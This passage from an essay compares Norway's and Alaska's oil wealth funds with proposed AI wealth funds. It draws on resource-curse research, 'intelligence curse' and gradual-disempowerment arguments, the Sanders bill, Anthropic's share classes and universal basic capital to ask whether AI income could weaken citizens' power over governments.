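Norway saves far more of its oil income than Alaska. The Norwegian government taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent, owns shares of many fields directly and holds two thirds of Equinor, the largest producer. All of its net income from these sources goes into the Government Pension Fund Global, which parliament created in 1990 and which received its first deposit in 1996. Parliament passes budgets that spend more than the government's other revenue, and a transfer from the fund covers the difference.

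Since 2001, a fiscal rule has guided the size of that transfer. Over time, Norway's government should spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, which it first estimated at 4 percent and, since 2017, at 3 percent. The rule allows exceptions, and the government spent more than 3 percent during the pandemic in 2020. The rule has lasted because the main parties support it, but a majority in parliament could drop it because it is a political commitment and not part of the constitution.

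At the end of 2025 Norway's fund was worth more than $2 trillion, or about $360,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people. Alaska's fund comes to about $125,000 per resident. Three percent of $2 trillion is $60 billion a year, enough to pay every Norwegian more than $10,000. Norway instead uses the money to cover about a quarter of the state budget. Norwegians receive it as hospitals, schools, pensions and lower taxes, and a person who wants a larger share has to seek it through politics.

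Norway also limits the fund's power over companies. The central bank, Norges Bank, manages the fund under rules from the finance ministry and invests only abroad, so politicians cannot use it to rescue or reward Norwegian businesses. The fund may not hold more than 10 percent of the voting shares in any listed company, so it votes at shareholder meetings but cannot control the companies. On average, it owns about 1.5 percent of the shares in the world's listed companies.

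The fund's strongest sanction is to sell its shares. An independent council recommended companies to exclude under ethical guidelines issued by the finance ministry, for example over serious human rights abuses or certain weapons. Norges Bank then decided whether to exclude them. In November 2025 parliament voted to suspend such divestments while a commission reviewed the guidelines. The fund had recently sold its shares in several companies because of their links to Israel's conduct in Gaza and the West Bank. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg warned that the existing rules might also force it to sell large technology companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which are among its most valuable holdings.

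Elected representatives made this decision in public, and voters could hold them responsible for it, which is how democratic control should work. But they changed the rules when an ethical rule threatened to become expensive. A state that gets part of its income from the profits of large companies has a reason to avoid offending or abandoning them, as premise 2 implies, even if its citizens firmly control it.

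### Why oil did not weaken Norwegian democracy

Norwegian local elections provide some evidence on whether public wealth makes voters passive. Many municipalities receive large revenues from hydroelectric plants, while others with similar laws and parties receive none. In *Voting When the Stakes Are High* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen, Jon Fiva and Gisle Natvik used these differences to show that municipalities with more hydropower revenue had higher turnout. Their explanation is that people have more reason to vote when the council they elect has more money to spend.

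That is the opposite of what the rentier theory would suggest, though the money went into public budgets rather than to residents as dividends. The study is also a limited test of the theory, because municipal councils cannot jail opponents or cancel elections, national law sets much of what they do, and their residents still pay taxes. Turnout also measures whether people take part, not whether politicians obey them. Lars-Erik Borge, Pernille Parmer and Ragnar Torvik found in *Local Natural Resource Curse?* (2015) that richer municipalities provided services less efficiently. But hydropower revenue reduced efficiency no more than other revenue did, so the waste seems to have come from having plenty of money rather than from having money that people had not paid in taxes.

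The most common explanation for Norway's success is that it was a democracy before it found oil. Norway adopted its constitution in 1814, made governments answerable to parliament in 1884 and gave all women the vote in 1913. By 1969, when companies found the first large oil field, the country had strong parties and unions, a free press and a capable civil service. Its officials also had decades of experience with foreign investors in a natural resource, because the state had regulated the ownership of waterfalls since the early 1900s. This history fits Masi and Ricciuti's finding that firmly democratic countries did not become less democratic after they discovered oil.

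Steinar Holden, an economist at the University of Oslo, cautions in *Avoiding the Resource Curse* (2013) that a country with weaker institutions cannot expect the same results from copying Norway's rules, because Norway's fund and fiscal rule work within institutions that already existed. A fund can help politicians who want to save, but it cannot make a government respect limits that nobody can enforce.

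Norway has also continued to depend on its taxpayers. About three quarters of its budget comes from sources other than the fund, mostly taxes on people and businesses outside the oil industry. Norwegians therefore still have the leverage that premise 4 assumes people have lost, so neither Norway nor the other rich democracies with oil are a test of that premise.

Some Norwegians think the fund has done less visible harm. In his book *Landet som ble for rikt* ("The Country That Became Too Rich", 2025), the economist Martin Bech Holte argues that easy money has led to wasteful projects, weak productivity growth and politicians who no longer have to set priorities. Productivity has also grown slowly in European countries without such a fund, so oil wealth cannot be the whole explanation. His complaint is about discipline rather than lost freedom, but it is relevant to premise 2 because a government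 that can cover a quarter of its spending from savings has less need to justify each expense to taxpayers.

Others want to send the money directly to people. Midttun (2026), in *Fra velferdsstat til folkekapitalisme* ("From welfare state to people's capitalism"), asks who should own the machines if AI produces more of the world's wealth, and whether the fund's returns should go more directly to citizens. This would move Norway toward Alaska's model. If an ordinary law set the payment, parliament would still decide its size, and any money moved from public services to the payment would no longer fund those services.

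## How far the evidence from oil applies to AI

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that governments that live on AI income might depend on their citizens even less than oil states do. In their account, states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money as taxpayers and workers, and because they can threaten a ruler by voting or revolting. Oil weakens the first reason, and AI that did most jobs more cheaply than people would remove it, because a government would earn nothing back from teaching children skills that no employer wanted.

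Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil because an oil state still needs people to run its economy, army and civil service, and AI and robots could replace them in all three. Oil also runs out, so oil states have a reason to prepare their people for other work, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do. AI would not run out, and it would keep improving.

They accept that Norway escaped the resource curse through good government, but they think few countries are democratic and honest enough to do the same. They note that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the 19th year in a row.

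Nor do they think people could rely on the threat of revolt, which won Omanis their schools and hospitals. They have three objections:

1. The threat leaves the government's incentives as they were, so rulers still have no economic reason to invest in people.
2. Rulers can return to repression once the danger has passed.
3. A government with advanced AI could detect nearly every threat early and defeat an uprising with cheap autonomous drones.

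Oman's benefits have outlasted the rebellion by decades, which counts against the second objection. The third objection is the most serious because, if it is right, people would lack the leverage that Omanis had.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose power in this way without anyone setting out to seize it. They give rentier states as an existing example and think other states could become like them if taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on work. In their view, sharing the money would not solve this problem and might make it worse, because people who had already lost their economic influence over the state would then depend on it for income, which would give it economic influence over them.

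### Weak comparisons with oil states

Some of this writing makes loose comparisons with oil states. Drago and Laine contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, where nearly three quarters of the people live on less than $2.15 a day despite an estimated $24 trillion in untapped minerals. Critics object that the two countries differ in too many other ways to compare. Congo has a long history of war and authoritarian rule, and its untapped minerals bring in no revenue. By Drago and Laine's own figures, natural resources supply a similar share of government revenue in both countries, about 30 percent in Norway and a third in Congo, so the share cannot explain the gap in living standards.

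*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI models, wrongly claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 (Eibl and Hertog, quoted in Drago and Laine). The evidence from the Gulf states supports a narrower claim, that a government funded by oil may treat its citizens well and still give them little power.

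Another objection is that economic dependence changes slowly, and that someone could use AI to stage a coup or spread propaganda long before the change mattered. Drago and Laine reply that coups become easier once the people in charge no longer need everyone else's labor.

The cross-country research is better evidence than a comparison of any two countries, but AI differs from oil in ways that affect how much of that research applies.

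### Who owns the asset

In most countries oil belongs to the state before anyone pumps it. Shares in AI companies already have owners, so a government has to get them through a tax, a purchase or a gift. A tax paid in shares, like the one Sanders proposes, needs an act of Congress. The U.S. government runs a deficit, so it would have to borrow to buy shares, as economists cited in the British magazine Prospect have warned. A gift depends on donors, who can change their minds. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), a newsletter essay, cites a report that Sam Altman had privately rejected the idea of giving the government a stake in OpenAI.

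Many oil rulers could collect the money without asking anyone, but a legislature that has to create an AI fund can bargain over the rules first, which helps citizens. However, the harm that Andersen and Ross found appeared only after governments took over oil profits that had been going to private companies. Most AI profits go to private shareholders today, so a large public fund would be a similar change and could cause similar harm. Private ownership also carries risks for citizens, since companies can spend their profits on politics.

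Unlike an oil field, capital can also be moved abroad. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) points out that capital moves much more easily than workers, so owners may take it out of the country unless governments cooperate. One proposal in the paper would base each company's contribution on its sales within the country. This might also help countries without large AI companies, which could otherwise only buy shares on the market, as Norway does.

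### One industry instead of the whole market

Norway invests its oil revenue in shares of thousands of companies around the world. An AI wealth fund like Sanders's would hold shares in a single industry, mostly in domestic companies, and their value would depend partly on laws made by the government that owns the fund.

AI stocks fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. In early November the Nasdaq index had its largest one-day fall in 19 months, and the chipmakers AMD and Micron each lost more than 17 percent, according to Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026). On December 4 the Nasdaq fell another 2.4 percent and Nvidia 7.8 percent. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion, unchanged in two months and nearly 20 percent below the company's target. But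 Anthropic's shares rose more than 4 percent to a record on December 4, according to *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. Because results can differ this much between AI companies, a fund with a stake in only one or two of them would be riskier than a fund invested across the industry.

If the $7 trillion in shares under Sanders's bill permanently lost a quarter of their value, the largest possible payment would fall from about $1,020 a person to about $770. The bill's averaging rule would only delay the cut.

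However, a fund might hold mostly AI shares to insure people against uncertainty about how AI develops. Growiec and colleagues attribute this argument for broad ownership of AI companies to the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. If AI replaced many workers, the shares would probably rise as wages fell. If AI disappointed investors, the shares would fall, but most people would still have their jobs. Norway's wider mix of shares would give less protection against lost wages.

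The risk is greater for a government that relies on the payout, because it can support the share price by relaxing safety rules or keeping out foreign competitors. Prospect suggests that giving up 5 percent of OpenAI might be a bargain for Altman if it discouraged regulation or led the government to ban Chinese models. Even Norway still issues licenses for oil and gas projects in the Arctic, but its fund holds foreign shares, which give the government little reason to protect any company at home. An AI fund would give its government that reason from the start, so the Norwegian model is a poor guide on this point.

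### Governments that need fewer people

Oil states still need soldiers, officials and some workers. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this need restrains a government. It cannot do too much harm to the communities where it recruits soldiers and police, and those recruits can refuse orders. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both restraints. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted laws, citizens might find it harder to challenge the government in court.

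This difference makes AI more dangerous than oil. Evidence from oil states would understate the danger because none of them has been able to do without people. An automated government would still depend on whoever controlled its AI systems, but that might be a handful of officials or a company.

How far governments could do without people depends on how much work AI can take over. Growiec and colleagues write total output as *Y = F(K, G(H, AI))*. *K* is physical capital, such as chips, robots and factories, *H* is human thinking work, and *G* combines that work with AI's. They compare three cases:

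- **AI remains a tool.** Output still depends on human work, so workers keep a stable share of income in the long run.
- **AI takes over some essential tasks but not others.** People move to the remaining tasks, where their work is scarce and well paid. Workers again keep a stable share in the end, though inequality may rise for a long time first.
- **AI can do every essential task.** Workers' share of income falls toward zero.

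Premise 1, the shift in state income from citizens' taxes to an asset, would therefore be permanent only in the last case. In that case, nearly all income would go to the owners of physical capital and very little to the owners of AI software, because software can be copied onto all the available hardware, which makes hardware the scarce input. A fund that held shares only in AI developers might receive little of this income unless those developers also owned the hardware. Sanders's bill, which covers chips, data centers and robotics, fits this forecast better than a stake in OpenAI does.

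In late 2026, the U.S. labor market did not yet resemble the last case. Xinhua reported that unemployment was 4 percent in November, the lowest since January 2025, although an economist it quoted attributed the fall mostly to people leaving the workforce.

### Democracies that can set the rules early

The United States and several other countries that might set up AI funds are already democracies, and there is little evidence that oil weakens existing democracies. This is encouraging for AI funds, but the democracies with oil kept taxing their people, which a highly automated country might not do.

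In another chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine accept that institutions can resist economic incentives for a time, but argue that incentives have more influence in the long run. They give the example of ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of warriors could dominate everyone else. Iron was easier to obtain, so rulers could arm large parts of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Changes like these took centuries, and much else changed in the meantime, so they don't show how quickly a modern democracy would weaken.

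A democracy can set rules for its fund while its government still needs its citizens. Irwin and colleagues argue that governments must pass AI taxes before they lose the incentive to do so, and the same reasoning applies to a fund. Alaskans acted early when they protected their fund's principal in the state constitution.

### Owning shares without control

Companies can separate a share's vote from its claim on profits. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did so before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its October filing created five classes of stock, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Four of them show who gets the money and who makes the decisions:

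| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, divided among all holders |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |

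Anthropic's trust elects four of the company's seven directors, and the general vote decides the other three, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The trustees choose new trustees. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company and Google owns 13.4 percent, but neither has a general vote. Anthropic warned in its filing that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter."

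Even if a public fund bought every Class A share, a single share with no claim on profits could outvote it, as long as most of the co-founders agreed on how to vote that share. Anthropic's share structure is elaborate, but many companies have several classes of stock. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class.

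Anthropic has also made a donation that resembles the 5 percent stakes Altman suggested. It committed 5 percent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, which might give money to charities or directly to groups of people (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). But the public has no say over these shares. The fund is a subsidiary that Anthropic wholly owns, and its shares are Class N. According to the filing as quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), Anthropic's board will decide who gets the money until it approves a governance structure.

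The Sanders bill would be harder to get around because it requires half of every class of stock. Anthropic would apparently have to issue a second Class F share and a second Class T share to the Treasury, which would give the fund enough votes to block decisions. A law that required only a percentage of a company's value could leave the public with no votes.

### The dispute over public voting shares

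Wilkins and Tucker think the main issue is whether the public will have a say in how a few companies change work and public debate. They credit full or partial government ownership of companies such as Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel with limiting the number of jobs moved abroad. They are more critical of how the Trump administration has acquired its stakes. It demanded 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel while ending an earlier grant program, then announced deals with more than two dozen companies, with little or no public debate. The Intel stake is now worth five times what the government paid, but the public had no part in the decision.

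Opponents worry about what governments would do with the votes. Kimball (2026) warns in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the government would have major control over the companies and a reason never to let them fail. Cameron argues that Sanders's fund could not keep influencing the companies while also paying for public benefits. Technology companies reinvest most of their profits and pay small dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to raise its 5 percent and would lose votes with every sale.

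Cameron's point is strongest for a small stake. A fund with half the votes could press companies to pay larger dividends, though this would leave the companies less to invest. The fund would still face a conflict whenever safety was expensive, because voting to delay a profitable but dangerous model would reduce the money for citizens' payments.

Even without a fund, the government has some conflict of interest over AI companies, because the federal corporate tax takes 21 percent of their taxable profits. But that tax applies to every industry, while a fund that held only AI shares would give the government a reason to favor AI over other industries. Nonvoting shares would be the worst arrangement for citizens' power, because they would give the government a new reason to go easy on the companies without giving it any more control over them.

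Voting shares would give the public something in return, but they would also let politicians interfere in the companies. How much harm that does depends on how well voters and courts can restrain the politicians. Chávez's use of Venezuela's state oil company shows the risk. Norway's fund avoids this problem by investing abroad and capping its stake in each company, so it is a precedent for sharing AI companies' profits but not for controlling the companies. Cameron asks why a government that wants to regulate AI companies would not simply regulate them. Defenders of voting shares have to show that public directors would stop harmful decisions that regulators would miss.

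### Universal basic capital

The claims on profits could also go to individuals instead of the state. Growiec and colleagues use the term universal basic capital for plans that give everyone a right to a share of the income from capital. In one version, large companies would transfer part of their stock to a public fund, which would issue an equal number of "supershares" to each person. People could not sell their supershares or acquire other people's, because otherwise those who needed cash would sell and ownership would become concentrated again.

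A tax could produce the same incomes as universal basic capital. Suppose capital earns $100 per person. The government could tax away $20 and pay everyone $20, or it could give everyone an equal claim on a fifth of the capital. Under the tax, the original owners keep the capital, so they have reasons to hide profits, move them abroad or oppose increases in the payment, although Growiec and colleagues call this part of their argument speculative. Income from universal basic capital would grow with the capital, without a new law for each increase.

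A government would probably find it somewhat harder to take individually owned holdings than to cut Alaska's dividend. The U.S. Constitution requires the government to compensate people when it takes private property. Alaskans had no such protection when their governor halved the dividend, because the payment depended on a yearly appropriation. But a government could still tax the income from people's holdings. Courts might also treat a holding that nobody can sell as a public benefit rather than property, so ordinary shares in people's own names would be safer than entries in a government program. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that workers have no accrued property right to Social Security benefits, even though they have paid into the system.

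Owning a claim on profits would give people votes only if the plan included voting rights. If people could elect the fund's managers directly, they would depend less on the chain of officials in the Sanders bill. Their holdings still would not let them bargain with the government as taxpayers can, because they would have nothing to withhold from it. Their ownership would protect them only as long as the government obeyed the courts.
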